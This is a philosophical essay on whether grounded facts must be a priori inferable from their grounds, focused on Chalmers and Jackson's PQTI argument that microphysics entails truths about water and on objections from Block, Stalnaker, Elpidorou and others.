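# Must grounded facts be inferable from the facts that ground them?

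## Grounding, inference and the ideal reasoner

Many facts hold because other facts do. Suppose a trucking company's drivers have stopped work over their pay and are picketing outside its gates. They are on strike because of what they are doing, together with some facts about who employs them. Philosophers call this relation *grounding*, and it differs from causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014), the source of the example, places the causes of the strike earlier, in such matters as the employer's handling of payroll deductions and benefits. Picketing is also not the same thing as striking, since drivers can strike by obeying every safety rule so strictly that work slows drastically.

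A perfect reasoner who knew where every driver was standing, what each of them refused to do, who employed them and what they wanted could easily infer that they were on strike, given the concept of a strike. It is much less clear whether such a reasoner could infer from a complete physical description of a brain that its owner is in pain. The same doubt arises about inferring experience from a complete description of a machine's computation. If grounded facts must always be inferable from their grounds, then wherever the inference fails, the physics or the computation does not ground the experience. Otherwise, the inference may fail because of our concepts, and the experience may still be grounded in the physics or the computation.

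### Grounding and its neighbours

Facts ground another fact when it holds in virtue of them, meaning that they explain it without causing it. Rosen (2010), in *Metaphysical Dependence*, concedes that nobody knows how to define grounding in more basic terms, and relies on examples and principles instead. For example, a glass is fragile in virtue of the arrangement of its molecules, and if the law forbids keeping a tiger as a pet in Princeton, some non-legal facts must make that so. According to his principles, no fact helps to ground itself, and no two facts help to ground each other. Rosen also assumes that whatever helps to ground one of a fact's grounds helps to ground the fact itself. Every part of a ground must help to explain the grounded fact, so a ground with an irrelevant fact added is no longer a ground. Most of these principles have critics, but they are the usual starting point.

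A *full ground* suffices by itself for the fact it grounds. The picketing is only a partial ground of the strike, since people who do not work for the company could picket too. The facts that Feldman is a doctor and that Feldman is a lawyer together fully ground the fact that Feldman is both. The fact that Fred is in New York alone fully grounds the fact that Fred is in New York or Rome.

*Necessitation* is a coarser relation than grounding. A necessitates B when B holds in every possible world where A holds. Since 2 + 3 = 5 holds in every possible world, the existence of my socks necessitates it, to use an example from an earlier version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. But nobody thinks that 2 + 3 = 5 holds in virtue of my socks. Necessitation can also run in both directions where grounding runs in only one. The city of Beijing and the set whose only member is Beijing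 exist in exactly the same worlds, so the existence of each necessitates the existence of the other, but the city grounds the set and not the reverse.

*Supervenience* is defined by comparing whole worlds. Higher-level properties supervene on lower-level ones when nothing can differ in its higher-level properties without differing in its lower-level ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* gives much the same definition. Chalmers (2012), in *Scrutability, Supervenience, and Grounding*, distinguishes supervenience from necessitation with an example about apples. Two worlds with the same distribution of apples have the same number of apples, so the number supervenes on the distribution. But the truths about seven particular apples do not necessitate that there are exactly seven, since there could be an eighth.

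Rosen uses a dispute in the philosophy of law to show why supervenience is no substitute for grounding. Legal positivists hold that social facts alone, ultimately the acts of officials and the practices around them, make the law what it is. Their opponents hold that moral facts play a part too. Both sides can accept that any two possible worlds with the same social facts have the same laws, because the opponents may well think that morality also supervenes on the social facts. So the two sides can agree on every claim about supervenience and still disagree about which facts make the law what it is.

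The last of the four relations is *a priori* entailment. A entails B *a priori* when someone who grasps the concepts and reasons enough can know "if A then B" without justification from experience. Chalmers and Jackson (2001) call this relation implication in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*. It can fail where necessitation holds. For example, "there is H2O" necessitates "there is water", but people had to discover that water is H2O. It can also hold where necessitation fails, as in a stock example that Chalmers discusses in *Grounding and Analyticity*, a set of lecture slides. Let "Julius" be a name for whoever invented the zip. Anyone who understands the name can know without investigation that if exactly one person invented the zip, Julius did. But Julius might have died in childhood and someone else might have been the zip's sole inventor, so "exactly one person invented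 the zip" does not necessitate "Julius invented the zip".

### What the requirement is, and what it is not

The *inferability requirement* is the thesis that if lower-level facts fully ground a higher-level fact, then the truths about the lower-level facts entail the truth about the higher-level fact a priori. It covers every case of full grounding, so a single clear exception would refute it. It does not apply to partial grounds, so it is no counterexample that a strike can't be inferred from a picket line alone.

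The converse of this thesis is false. Some truths can entail another a priori without grounding it. Chalmers's example takes three microphysical truths, A, B and C, each ascribing, say, a charge to a different particle. Any reasoner can infer A from "A and (B or C)" by dropping the second half. But A does not hold in virtue of that conjunction. Instead, A and "B or C" together ground the conjunction. If the conjunction also grounded A, A would help to ground itself, which is inconsistent with Rosen's principles. Chalmers uses the example to show that necessitation does not suffice for grounding. It equally shows that inferability does not suffice, since A follows from the conjunction by logic alone.

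One can infer "Fred is a bachelor" and "Fred is male and unmarried" from each other, but on the usual view, which Chalmers shares, only the inference to "Fred is a bachelor" follows the order of explanation. Also, an a priori truth follows a priori from anything at all, so whoever can prove that 2 + 3 = 5 can also know, trivially, that if my socks exist then 2 + 3 = 5.

Block, in *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground* (2015), makes a complaint of this kind against a family of accounts that reduce the mind to something physical. Suppose we can infer that a human is in pain from the physical truths about the human, and that an octopus is in pain from quite different physical truths about the octopus. We could make both inferences and still not know what makes the two pains alike. Block holds that a physicalist must give an answer, by identifying a physical similarity that grounds the similarity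 in how the pains feel. Whether or not physicalists must do this, the two inferences do not provide that answer.

A more modest claim, and one much easier to accept, is that inferability is good evidence of grounding. When someone works out the strike from the behaviour of the drivers, the inference plainly follows the explanation, and it is reasonable to treat similar inferences, from small things to the larger things they make up, in the same way unless we find a reason not to. But the evidence is only as good as our independent knowledge of which facts come first. Chalmers tries to build that order into a relation called *conceptual grounding*. For A to ground B in this sense, roughly, B must follow from A by virtue of the concepts involved, and the concepts in A must be prior to those in B. "Male" and "unmarried" are prior to "bachelor", which settles the direction of grounding in Fred's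 case.

The evidential claim and the requirement also differ in what follows from a failed inference. The failure rules out full grounding under the requirement, but under the evidential claim it is at most a reason to doubt full grounding, and other evidence may outweigh it.

### What the ideal reasoner has and lacks

The *ideal reasoner* in these theses has a famous precedent. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the positions of all things, and was vast enough to analyse them. To this intellect, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain" (*Laplace's Demon*, on the website Information Philosopher, reprints the passage). Laplace's intellect uses laws to compute the future from the present, whereas the ideal reasoner must infer higher-level facts from lower-level ones, usually about the same time.

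The ideal reasoner is free of the human limits of memory, attention and reasoning, so it can hold a description of every particle in mind and never gets distracted or makes a mistake. A further question is how far the idealisation should go, and in particular whether an inference counts if it needs more steps than any computer could ever take.

The reasoner may not gather further information from experience, whether by running an experiment, looking through a window or asking the drivers. The starting description may not contain the answer either. Chalmers and Jackson point out that the claim becomes trivial if we can use the word "water" in the facts from which we infer where the water is. The reasoner does have the concepts, and having a concept does not require having a definition. Chalmers and Jackson argue this from a case of Edmund Gettier's. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones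 owns a Ford, and concludes from this alone that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones does not own a Ford but, by luck, Brown is in Barcelona. Most philosophers judge, without making any observation, that Smith does not know that one or the other is true. They also have no agreed definition of knowledge to apply, since by 2001 four decades of attempts had failed to produce one.

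This makes the requirement much easier to satisfy than it may look. It is met if someone who has a concept, such as "strike" or "knowledge", and knows the lower-level facts could tell whether the concept applies. Nobody has to translate the word into lower-level terms.

### Facts and the sentences that state them

Grounding holds between facts, but a priori entailment holds between sentences or the thoughts they express. This makes it hard to say whether a grounded fact is inferable. From "Mark Twain wrote novels", a reasoner can infer "Mark Twain wrote something", but can't infer "Samuel Clemens wrote something" without learning that Twain was Clemens. On a natural view, the two conclusions state the same fact, so that fact is inferable under one description but not the other.

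Philosophers disagree about how finely to divide facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two broad approaches. On the first, facts consist only of things and properties in the world, so the fact that a liquid is H2O and the fact that it is water may well be the same fact. Neither would then ground the other, since no fact grounds itself. On the second, facts also contain concepts, so these are probably two facts, and one may ground the other. The philosopher Carrie Jenkins has proposed an intermediate view, on which grounding can depend on how we think of a fact. A fact about someone's nervous system, described in neural terms, might then ground the same fact described as "being in pain".

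Rosen distinguishes grounding from word meaning. On a standard chemical account, to be an acid is to be a proton donor, so hydrochloric acid is an acid in virtue of donating protons. That account describes what acids are, and ordinary speakers may use the word "acid" without having anything like it in mind.

So the requirement needs some restriction on which sentences count. If it had to hold under every description, the Twain and Clemens case would be a counterexample. Chalmers restricts it to sentences composed of *super-rigid* expressions, which pick out the same thing in every possible world and however the actual world turns out to be. "Water" is not super-rigid, because if the liquid in our lakes had turned out to have a different chemical make-up, "water" would have referred to a different substance. "Zero", "plus" and "cause" are better candidates, and "conscious" is a disputed one.

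This restriction allows a short argument for the requirement. Suppose A fully grounds B, and we have stated both in super-rigid terms. If full grounds necessitate what they ground, then "if A then B" is a necessary truth. Chalmers holds that a sentence containing only super-rigid expressions is necessary if and only if it is a priori. It follows that A entails B a priori.

Each premise has opponents. Many physicalists deny the link between necessity and the a priori in the case of experience, and Chalmers grants that their position is "far from obviously wrong". The more common view is that full grounds necessitate what they ground, and Rosen adopts it as a principle. Trogdon also defends it in *Grounding*, but partly by appeal to a "broadly epistemic constraint on grounding", which someone who doubts the inferability requirement might not accept.

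Chudnoff, in *Grounding and Entailment*, denies that grounded facts must be inferable from their grounds. Suppose a university department has three members and each of them likes disco. These three facts plausibly ground the fact that every member likes disco. But they do not necessitate it, because there could have been a fourth member who hates disco. Nor could an ideal reasoner infer it from them. An obvious reply is that the ground is incomplete without a fourth fact, that these three are the only members. Chudnoff answers that this fact may merely *enable* the other three to ground the generalization, without being part of the ground.

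Chudnoff supports this with a harder case. Seeing what looks like a red light ahead justifies you in believing that there is one, unless you know you have taken a pill that makes green things look red, or think you are hallucinating, or meet any of endless other conditions. A list of everything that must not be the case would be too jumbled to explain anything, and "nothing defeats the justification" would be empty. This is a fair point about justification, but it gives little support in the disco case, where the missing fact is short, natural and plainly part of why the generalisation is true. Rosen completes such grounds by adding a fact of this kind, about what things there are. Even someone who sides with Chudnoff could keep a version of the requirement by letting the reasoner know the enabling conditions as well as the grounds.

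The notion of grounding does not by itself settle whether grounded facts must be inferable from their grounds. Rosen describes a view on which a person is in pain in virtue of the firing of certain nerve fibres, although one could know everything about the nature of pain without knowing anything about those fibres. Rosen does not endorse the view, but finds no conclusive case against it.

### The history of the question and the positions on experience

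In 1983 Joseph Levine introduced the term *explanatory gap* for the situation in which a physical account of pain leaves open why pain feels the way it does. A year later Horgan (1984), in *Supervenience and Cosmic Hermeneutics*, used "cosmic hermeneutics" to name the project of inferring higher-level truths from microphysical ones, though he allowed the reasoner to use some identities that people discover by experience. During the 1990s physicalists generally agreed that their view required supervenience, and their opponents attacked the supervenience claim, often by arguing that truths about experience can't be derived a priori from physics. Frank Jackson and David Chalmers both held that microphysical truths entail ordinary macroscopic truths a priori, and they defended this view against Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker in a joint paper in 2001. Kit Fine, Jonathan Schaffer and Gideon Rosen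 then revived the notion of grounding. Schaffer, in *The Ground Between the Gaps* (2017), credits Fine with leading the revival and uses grounding to state views such as physicalism as claims about explanation. Meanwhile, the older question about inference has been extended to computers. Taylor (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that a conscious mind could probably run inside an encrypted computation.

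Five positions on experience come up again and again in this literature.

- A priori physicalists hold that experience is wholly physical and that an ideal reasoner could infer it from the physical truths.
- A posteriori physicalists hold that experience is wholly physical although no reasoner could infer it from the physical truths alone. As Howell (2015), in *The Physicalist's Tight Squeeze*, explains, the two camps agree about what the world is like and differ only over what one could know a priori.
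- Ground physicalists hold that mental facts are distinct from physical facts but grounded in them. Blaesi (2018), in *Grounding, Physicalism, and the Explanatory Gap*, places the view between reductive and non-reductive physicalism, since it does not require anyone to identify the mental with the physical or to define it in physical terms.
- Dualists hold that facts about experience are fundamental, though laws of nature may tie them to physical facts.
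- Computational functionalists hold that carrying out the right computation is enough for experience.

The inferability requirement causes the most difficulty for ground physicalists. If they accept it, they must also hold that an ideal reasoner could infer facts about pain from physical facts, so they can no longer accept the explanatory gap while maintaining that the physical facts ground pain. If dualists can show that no reasoner could make this inference, they can use the requirement to conclude that the physical facts do not fully ground pain. Computational functionalists who think that computation fully grounds experience face the same choice at the level of computation. They must either accept that an ideal reasoner could work out what a system feels from the truths about its computation or reject the requirement.

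## Water and the microphysical truths

Water is a good first case for the inferability requirement, since hardly anyone doubts that a lake is full of water because of what its molecules are doing. If a perfect reasoner who knew all of physics still could not work out that there is water in the lake, the requirement would fail in what looks like one of the clearest cases of full grounding. Chalmers and Jackson hold that the reasoner could work it out if three things were added to the physics. Their thesis covers ordinary truths about nature, such as "water boils at 100 degrees Centigrade" and "there are many living beings", and leaves aside psychology, society and values. They wrote about entailment and explanation rather than grounding, so it is not obvious how their argument bears on grounding.

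### Building the base

The base begins with P, the conjunction of all *microphysical truths*, which are the truths about the fundamental entities, properties and laws of a completed physics. Chalmers and Jackson stipulate that physics excludes anything both fundamental and mental. They also assume that P gives the position, velocity and mass of every microscopic entity. They suggest avoiding complications from quantum mechanics by assuming something like David Bohm's interpretation, on which particles always have definite positions.

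P describes the particles but leaves open whether anything else exists. Someone who knew only P therefore could not infer "there are no angels". Nor could they infer "all living beings contain DNA", since there might be living beings that physics does not describe. A second statement, T (for "that's all"), is added to rule out such extras. One world *outstrips* another if it contains a duplicate of the other as a proper part, but not vice versa. T states that our world is a *minimal* P-world, meaning a world where P holds that outstrips no other world where P holds. Any world with our physics and an angel outstrips a world with the same physics and no angel, so it is not minimal. P and T together therefore entail a priori that there are no angels.

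P and T describe the world from no particular point of view, like a map without a "you are here" marker. Suppose the lakes on a distant planet, which philosophers call Twin Earth, contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but consists of another compound, XYZ. The reasoner can find both planets on the map but can't tell which one it lives on, so it can't tell whether its word "water" stands for H2O or XYZ. The indexical part, I, supplies the marker. It consists of two truths, "I am A" and "now is B", where A is a description that fits exactly one individual and B is a description that fits exactly one time. To infer "there is water in this lake", the reasoner needs I both to tell what "water" stands for and to tell which lake "this" refers to, since that also depends on where one is.

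The last addition is Q, the conjunction of all *phenomenal truths*, which are truths about what it is like to have particular experiences. We call a stove hot or an apple red partly because of the experiences they cause. If nobody could infer those experiences from physics, nobody could infer from physics that the stove is hot either. Chalmers and Jackson wanted an argument that would not depend on whether experience follows from physics, so they put all the truths about experience into the base, along with any fundamental laws that govern experiences or connect them with physical states. With Q added, T becomes the claim that our world is minimal among those where both P and Q hold, because the old version would be false if experience were something over and above physics.

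The whole base is called PQTI. The thesis is that for any ordinary truth M about nature, PQTI entails M a priori.

### Using a concept without defining it

Nobody can define "water" in terms of particles, but Chalmers and Jackson argue that we don't need such a definition to infer truths about water from truths about particles. They emphasize the Gettier case, in which Smith infers a truth from a false belief about Jones's Ford. We can tell from the story that Smith lacks knowledge, even though we have no definition of knowledge and the story never uses the word "know".

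Perhaps we judge such cases by a simpler rule, such as "a belief inferred only from a false belief is not knowledge". Chalmers and Jackson reply that the list of such rules seems endless, since otherwise we would have a satisfactory definition of knowledge by now. Philosophers also test proposed rules against cases like Smith's, and give up a rule when it conflicts with their judgement about the case. So the judgement doesn't depend on the rule.

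They conclude from this that having a concept is, at least in part, being able to say what it applies to, given enough information about how the world might turn out. The sentence "if a glass contains H2O, it contains water" is not a priori, because its first half contains too little information. If we add the facts about where H2O is, how it behaves and how it looks, the longer conditional can be a priori. This is consistent with Saul Kripke's view that water is necessarily H2O, although people had to discover it. On that view, XYZ could not have been water if the stuff in our lakes is in fact H2O. But we can still reason in advance about what we should conclude if the stuff in our lakes turned out to be XYZ.

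Chalmers and Jackson allow for exceptions. It may be impossible to infer truths about time from any description that does not already use the concept of time. The same may be true of space, cause and consciousness. Water does not seem to be as basic as these.

### From particles to the lake

The inference from PQTI to water has two steps. In the first, the reasoner works out a large-scale description of the world in the language of physics. The reasoner knows the position and mass of every particle, so it can calculate the mass in any region, how the matter there moves, and which parts of it hold together when pushed. Chalmers and Jackson say this involves "only a change of scale". (If it is not a priori that the masses of the parts add up to the mass of the whole, they are willing to build the principle into P.) From P, Q and I, the reasoner also learns which physical conditions go with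 which experiences, and so how any body of matter would look and feel to someone nearby. By the end of this step, it knows that a certain basin holds a great mass of H2O, which flows, freezes over in winter and looks clear in a glass.

The second step goes from this description to "there is water in this lake". People usually recognise water by how it looks and behaves, though chemists sometimes correct them. The reasoner has all the information that both rely on. Chalmers and Jackson then go through the ways in which the conclusion might still be false. The facts about the structure of the region rule out an illusion, and the reasoner can rule out an imitation because it knows the liquid's composition. The stuff in the world's other lakes might be different, but the reasoner knows about those lakes too, and knows from I which planet it is on. If every such hypothesis conflicts with something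 in PQTI, the reasoner can know that if PQTI is true, there is water in this lake. It can know this without any evidence that PQTI is true, since all the empirical information is in the "if" part.

This is an argument by elimination, so it depends on the list of hypotheses being complete. I can't think of one that is missing. But a critic could also deny that the reasoner can eliminate the hypotheses using only the base and the concept of water.

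To illustrate the idealisation, Chalmers and Jackson imagine a human with a "virtual world" machine. A supercomputer stores P and calculates the large-scale facts from the small-scale ones, and a virtual reality device gives the user the experiences that Q describes. The user can also select any region and find out what the matter there consists of, how it behaves and how it looks. Someone who knew nothing else about the world could go to the lake, zoom in on the molecules, see the surface as a swimmer sees it and then say that there is water there. The machine only stores and processes what is in PQTI, so if the user can tell, the conditional from PQTI to water is plausibly a priori. But somebody had to program the machine to turn data about particles into recognisable scenes, and it matters a good deal whether the programmer needed to know anything that isn't in PQTI.

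### Block and Stalnaker's objections

This argument was aimed mainly at Block and Stalnaker's *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* (1999). They held that microphysical truths do not entail truths about water a priori, although water is plainly physical. If they are right, a similar failure of a priori entailment for experience would be no reason to think that experience is not physical.

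Block and Stalnaker argue in part that "water" has no suitable analysis. The obvious candidate is "the waterish stuff around here", where "waterish" is short for clear, liquid, drinkable and so on. They describe situations in which more than one kind of stuff around here is waterish, and suggest that the analysis would have to say "the unique waterish stuff". Chalmers and Jackson agree that no neat analysis will work. If our lakes turned out to hold two different liquids in roughly equal amounts, we would say that there are two kinds of water, but if one of them occurred only in small pockets, we might say that only the other was water. They point out that we can judge from the armchair what "water" would apply to in such cases, and that their argument needs this ability. If the lack of an analysis of "water" showed that truths about water are not inferable, the lack of an analysis of "knowledge"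 would show that Smith's lack of knowledge is not inferable either.

In their Twin Earth objection, Block and Stalnaker imagine someone on Twin Earth trying to deduce, from a complete physics and a description of some H2O molecules in a kettle, that the H2O would boil. On Twin Earth, "boiling" stands for something that XYZ does, so the inhabitants would say, truly, that if there were H2O and it behaved like that, it would not be boiling. They could hardly deduce, then, that it would boil. Chalmers and Jackson reply by distinguishing two conditionals. The inhabitants' conditional is about how things would have been, given that the liquid around them is actually XYZ, and it bears on what is necessary. A priori entailment concerns what to conclude if a description turns out to be true of the actual world. If the inhabitants discovered that their own kettles had contained H2O all along, they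 should conclude that H2O boils.

Block and Stalnaker also give a version without Twin Earth. A woman on Earth who has never heard of molecules is given the true physical theory and a microphysical description of some boiling water. She can't tell that it describes boiling, because for all she knows it is true of some other liquid somewhere else. Chalmers and Jackson answer that she lacks the locating information that I supplies. Both replies seem right to me.

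The case of "ghost heat" tests T instead. Suppose everything is microphysically as it is now, but a non-physical stuff also does everything that molecular motion does to warm things. Block and Stalnaker say that there would then be two kinds of heat, so it would be false that heat is molecular motion even though P was true. Chalmers and Jackson doubt that this makes sense, but answer that T excludes it in any case, since a world with ghost heat is not minimal. Block and Stalnaker expected this answer, and object that T is not part of microphysics and that putting it there would make physicalism true by the definition of physics. Chalmers and Jackson agree that T is not part of microphysics, but say they never needed it to be, because the thesis is about what P and T entail together. That is a fair answer to the objection, but it also means the base contains a truth that is neither microphysical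 nor inferable from P.

A more troublesome objection, from Block and Stalnaker, is that our judgements about imaginary cases draw on our concepts and also on theories and habits of reasoning picked up from our scientific culture. For example, we may prefer the simplest way of applying a word because we have learned from experience that the world is fairly simple. They mention "rheumatism", which people came to use for a syndrome after scientists found various underlying diseases. When people found two substances underlying "jade", they decided that there were two sorts of jade. It is unclear whether someone who merely understood these words could have said beforehand how to apply them after such discoveries.

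Chalmers and Jackson allow that speakers cannot always work out from the armchair what a word applies to. "Rheumatism" may have been indeterminate, in which case speakers were free to choose, and their choice changed the concept a little. In the normal case, Chalmers and Jackson say, an empirical belief can help cause us to have a concept without justifying our use of it. Suppose we believe that the world is simple and are given a detailed description of a world that is not. We can still say from the armchair what "water" would apply to if the description were true. Our belief can't justify that judgement, because the description contradicts the belief. If we instead use the belief only for descriptions on which it comes out true, we can infer it from the description and don't need to assume it separately. The argument seems good to me, but it assumes that we can make these judgements from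 the armchair at all, even when the description is in terms of particles.

### Identities and explanation

Block and Stalnaker also offer a different account of how physics explains facts about water. On their account, scientists discover by experience that water is H2O, then use this identity to explain what water does by explaining what H2O does. They say the identity itself needs no explanation because identities don't have explanations, and compare it to "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens". Both accounts have had supporters, and sometimes the same person has supported both. Seeger, studying Joseph Levine's use of the boiling water example, finds an earlier version in which explanation is a deduction that relies on conceptual analysis, and a later one in which a reduction is justified by its explanatory power.

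Chalmers and Jackson accept that people discover such identities by experience, but deny that experience supplies anything missing from PQTI. Someone who knew the whole truth about H2O, including where it is, what it does and how it looks, could infer that it is water. Even the identity of Twain and Clemens is inferable from a rich enough base, though not from "Mark Twain wrote novels". Suppose we know that a man's parents knew him as Samuel Clemens, that he published *Huckleberry Finn* under the name "Mark Twain", and that our present use of both names goes back to him. Someone who granted all this but still insisted that Twain never existed, and that Clemens merely used the name, would have nothing left to find out and would at most be choosing to use a name differently.

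This leads Chalmers and Jackson to argue that reductive explanation needs a priori entailment. When the lower-level truths entail the higher-level one a priori, nothing about the link between them remains to be explained. A dualist theory might instead connect brain states with experiences by fundamental laws of nature. We could then infer the experiences from the physical truths and these laws together, but nobody would call this a reductive explanation, because the laws are extra premises that nothing in physics explains. If the links were identities rather than laws, but still not inferable from the physical truths, we would have to infer them from correlations, just as we infer the laws, and they too would be unexplained extra premises. Calling them identities may change what exists according to the theory, but not how much it explains. Chalmers and Jackson allow that someone could still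 call this "reductive explanation" in a looser sense, but say that it would be very unlike the way physics explains water.

I think this is right about explanation, in the sense of what we can come to understand, but less clearly right about grounding. To say that the molecular facts ground the presence of water is to say that they explain it, but someone could hold that they do so whether or not any reasoner could follow the explanation. Chalmers and Jackson's comparison shows that we would understand less if identities could not be inferred, but not that less would be grounded, which is what the inferability requirement needs.

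Jackson later gives a different argument about water in *Physicalism and the A Priori*. Suppose that being water is the same property as being H2O. Being H2O necessitates being H2O a priori, because every property necessitates itself a priori. So, if we are talking about the properties themselves, being H2O must also necessitate being water a priori. Otherwise one property would both have and lack the same feature. Jackson concludes that the words or concepts must make "water is H2O" a posteriori. Some object that only sentences or concepts can stand in a priori relations. He replies that many a priori questions in metaphysics, such as whether an object can be two different colours at once, are about things, not words.

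Whoever is right about that, Jackson's point helps to identify the grounding facts. If "the lake contains H2O" and "the lake contains water" state the same fact, then neither grounds the other, and the requirement doesn't apply to the pair. The facts that ground the presence of water are then lower-level facts about particular particles and what they are doing. The a posteriori identity no longer links a ground to what it grounds, but the reasoner may still need it to state the conclusion using the word "water".

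### Tacit theories

Chalmers and Jackson take it to be clear that we judge the Gettier case with our concepts alone, and argue that water is no different. In *H2O, 'Water', and Transparent Reduction*, Polger accepts this comparison between knowledge and water for the sake of argument, but doubts that we rely on concepts alone in either case. He borrows an example from Terry Horgan and David Henderson in which someone learns the concept *pixel* while an instructor explains why one monitor is better than another. The learner also picks up facts about monitors, perhaps including that Samsung makes them. Their later armchair judgements about monitors may draw on these facts as well as on the concept.

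Polger also cites Timothy Williamson, who thinks that we judge imaginary cases with a general ability to tell what would happen if something were so. We have sharpened this ability over a lifetime of experience, and often can't put what we know into words. Williamson points out that a few philosophers think Smith does have knowledge. They may be mistaken, but by any reasonable standard they understand the word "know". Polger objects that Chalmers and Jackson have not ruled out these accounts, though he does not try to prove that any one of them is correct. He adds that even if their inference worked, it would show only one way of explaining water reductively, and physicalists could still look for others.

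How far this affects the inferability requirement depends on what kind of knowledge the extra knowledge is. It might be a priori without coming from our concepts. Polger thinks this would commit Chalmers and Jackson to more rationalism than they want, but it would be compatible with the requirement, which is only that the reasoner should need no justification from experience. If the extra knowledge is empirical, it does threaten the requirement. Chalmers and Jackson could then reply, as they did about simplicity, that the reasoner can get any true empirical belief from the base. Even Williamson's wordless sense of how things go is a sense of how water, people and so on behave, and PQTI covers all of that in far more detail than anyone's experience. This answer seems reasonable, provided the reasoner can infer truths about how water behaves from truths about particles.

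### Bridge principles

Elpidorou, in *Blocking the A Priori Passage*, argues that a reasoner can't infer the truths about water from the microphysical truths. He says that Chalmers and Jackson rely on a *Conceptual Competence Principle*, which holds that anyone competent with a large-scale concept such as *water* can tell a priori what it applies to, given a complete microphysical description of a world. Their argument fails without this principle, he says, but accepting it leaves them with a dilemma, because they must either give reasons for it or claim that it is simply part of having a concept.

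Elpidorou finds no good reason to think that having the concept of water enables someone to identify water from a microphysical description. Ordinary speakers can pick out water from a description that uses words like "clear" and "drinkable", but not from a list of particles, and we don't conclude that they lack the concept. The Gettier case doesn't support the claim either. The story about Smith avoids the word "know", but it describes beliefs, cars and inferences, not anything at a lower level.

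The alternative is that the ability comes with the concept. Elpidorou thinks that the reasoner would then need *bridge principles*, general principles that take one from lower-level facts to a higher-level fact. If these principles are part of the concept of water, then everyone who has the concept already knows which arrangements of particles are water. Ordinary speakers don't know this, and building the principles into the concept would also make the thesis trivial. The principles can't be part of P either, because P is purely microphysical and including them would again make the thesis trivial. So the reasoner would have to infer them from PQTI.

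Elpidorou's argument against this last option focuses on the change of scale. Before the reasoner can say anything about large objects, it has to know which collections of particles are objects. It can't use density, since it must already have picked something out to measure its density. It could look for particles whose paths overlap, but it would need to know how much they must overlap and for how long. Elpidorou compares a picture on a screen. An array of pixels determines the picture, but one needs further information to tell from the pixels what the picture represents. He also considers the reply that a complete physics would include the missing principles. He answers that a physical theory can be complete in the sense that it describes everything there is without containing any information about how its small-scale descriptions relate to large-scale ones.

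I think Elpidorou is right about the Gettier case. It shows that one can apply a concept without a definition, which is what Chalmers and Jackson first used it for, but it doesn't show that one can infer facts at one level from facts at another. The rest of the argument is less convincing. Ordinary speakers struggle with lists of particles largely because no human can keep track of so many, but the ideal reasoner can. The reasoner can also calculate the mass in a region without first deciding whether there is an object there, just as a surveyor can measure the rainfall in a square kilometre that isn't a field or a town. Water is a kind of stuff, so the reasoner may be able to tell that it is present without knowing how many objects there are or where each one ends. Someone who knew the position and colour of every pixel, and had the concept of a circle, could work out whether there was a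 circle on the screen. What a photograph represents may depend on who took it and of what, but the corresponding facts about the lake's surroundings are in the base.

This still leaves Chalmers and Jackson needing to prove that the change of scale is a priori, which they mostly just assert. Talking about stuff doesn't avoid the question of whether atoms make up a molecule, because that question is about objects. Q also helps a lot in answering Elpidorou, because it includes how the lake looks and how its water tastes. This information helps the reasoner connect a description in the language of physics with the familiar terms in which people recognise water.

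### "I am Australian" and "there are no angels"

The need for I and T raises the further worry that a truth might be grounded in physics but not be inferable from physics without these additions.

Suppose Frank Jackson says, truly, "I am Australian". Presumably, facts about Jackson and Australia make this true. The reasoner might infer from them that Jackson is Australian, but it could not infer "I am Australian" without being told that it is Jackson. A defender of the requirement can say that there is only one fact here, which the reasoner can infer under one description but not another, as with Twain and Clemens. Chalmers's restriction to super-rigid expressions would exclude "I", since what "I" picks out depends on who is speaking.

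That answer is less attractive to those who think that facts contain ways of thinking about things, and that Jackson's first-person fact is therefore different from the one we can all state. They must explain what grounds the first-person fact. If part of the ground is a locating fact, then P was never the full ground, and adding I to the base supplies what was missing. But they could instead say that the impersonal facts ground the first-person fact by themselves. This would be a real exception to the unrestricted requirement, and its defender would have to retreat to the restricted one. That has a drawback here, because the restriction excludes "water" and "this" as well as "I". The restricted requirement would apply to the fact about the lake only under some more neutral description of what is in it.

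"There are no angels" is different, because it does not follow from P however we restate it. But P doesn't necessitate the absence of angels either, since there could have been the same particles and some angels as well. If full grounds necessitate what they ground, as most people think, then P does not fully ground the absence of angels, and the requirement does not imply that one can infer it from P. One can infer it if T is added to the ground, but the ground then includes something that is not a microphysical truth. Physicalists should not mind this very much, since they need some such clause to state their own view. Someone who agrees with Chudnoff about the department whose members like disco might say that T merely enables P to ground the absence of angels and is not part of the ground. A defender of the requirement would then have to allow the reasoner to know the enabling conditions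 too.

"There is water in this lake" hardly needs T at all. An extra angel somewhere would not make the lake any drier.

### What Q is doing in the base

If their argument works, Chalmers and Jackson derive truths about water from physics together with every truth about experience, not from physics alone. Levine pointed out, as Elpidorou reports, that this leaves two possibilities. Either PTI, the base without Q, entails truths about water a priori, or it entails neither all the truths about experience nor all the truths about water. The argument doesn't rule out the second, as Chalmers and Jackson acknowledge. They think that we apply concepts like *water* and *tiger* partly by how things look, so PTI will yield truths about water only if it also yields truths about how water looks. They compare this to how scientists have explained what heat does and set aside how it feels.

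This matters more for grounding than it did for their purposes. Lakes held water long before anything could see or taste it, so it is hard to believe that experiences are part of what makes a lake full of water. The physical facts seem to be enough to ground the fact that it is. If the inferability requirement is true, a reasoner must be able to infer that fact from the physical truths alone. But if the concept of water involves how water looks, and nobody can infer that from physics, the requirement already seems to fail for water.

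A defender can reply that how water looks only helps to settle which stuff the word "water" stands for. Without Q, the reasoner could still infer that the basin holds a large amount of H2O that flows, evaporates and falls again as rain. On a coarse view of facts, this is the same fact we report when we say the lake is full of water, and the reasoner lacks only our word "water". Or perhaps the reasoner could recognise water from what it does, without knowing how it looks to anyone. Either reply may be correct, but each needs its own argument. Chalmers and Jackson's argument includes all the truths about experience in its base, so it does not show that physics alone entails that there is water in the lake.

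## The atoms and the molecule

Chalmers and Jackson's reasoner gets from particles to large bodies by what they call a mere change of scale. Schaffer argues that even the smallest step in this change is not a priori. If two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom are bonded in the usual way, he argues, it does not follow a priori that there is also a fourth thing, the H2O molecule they make up. He is not concerned with the later step from H2O to water. If he is right, and the atoms nevertheless fully ground the molecule, then the inferability requirement is false for a reason unrelated to conscious experience.

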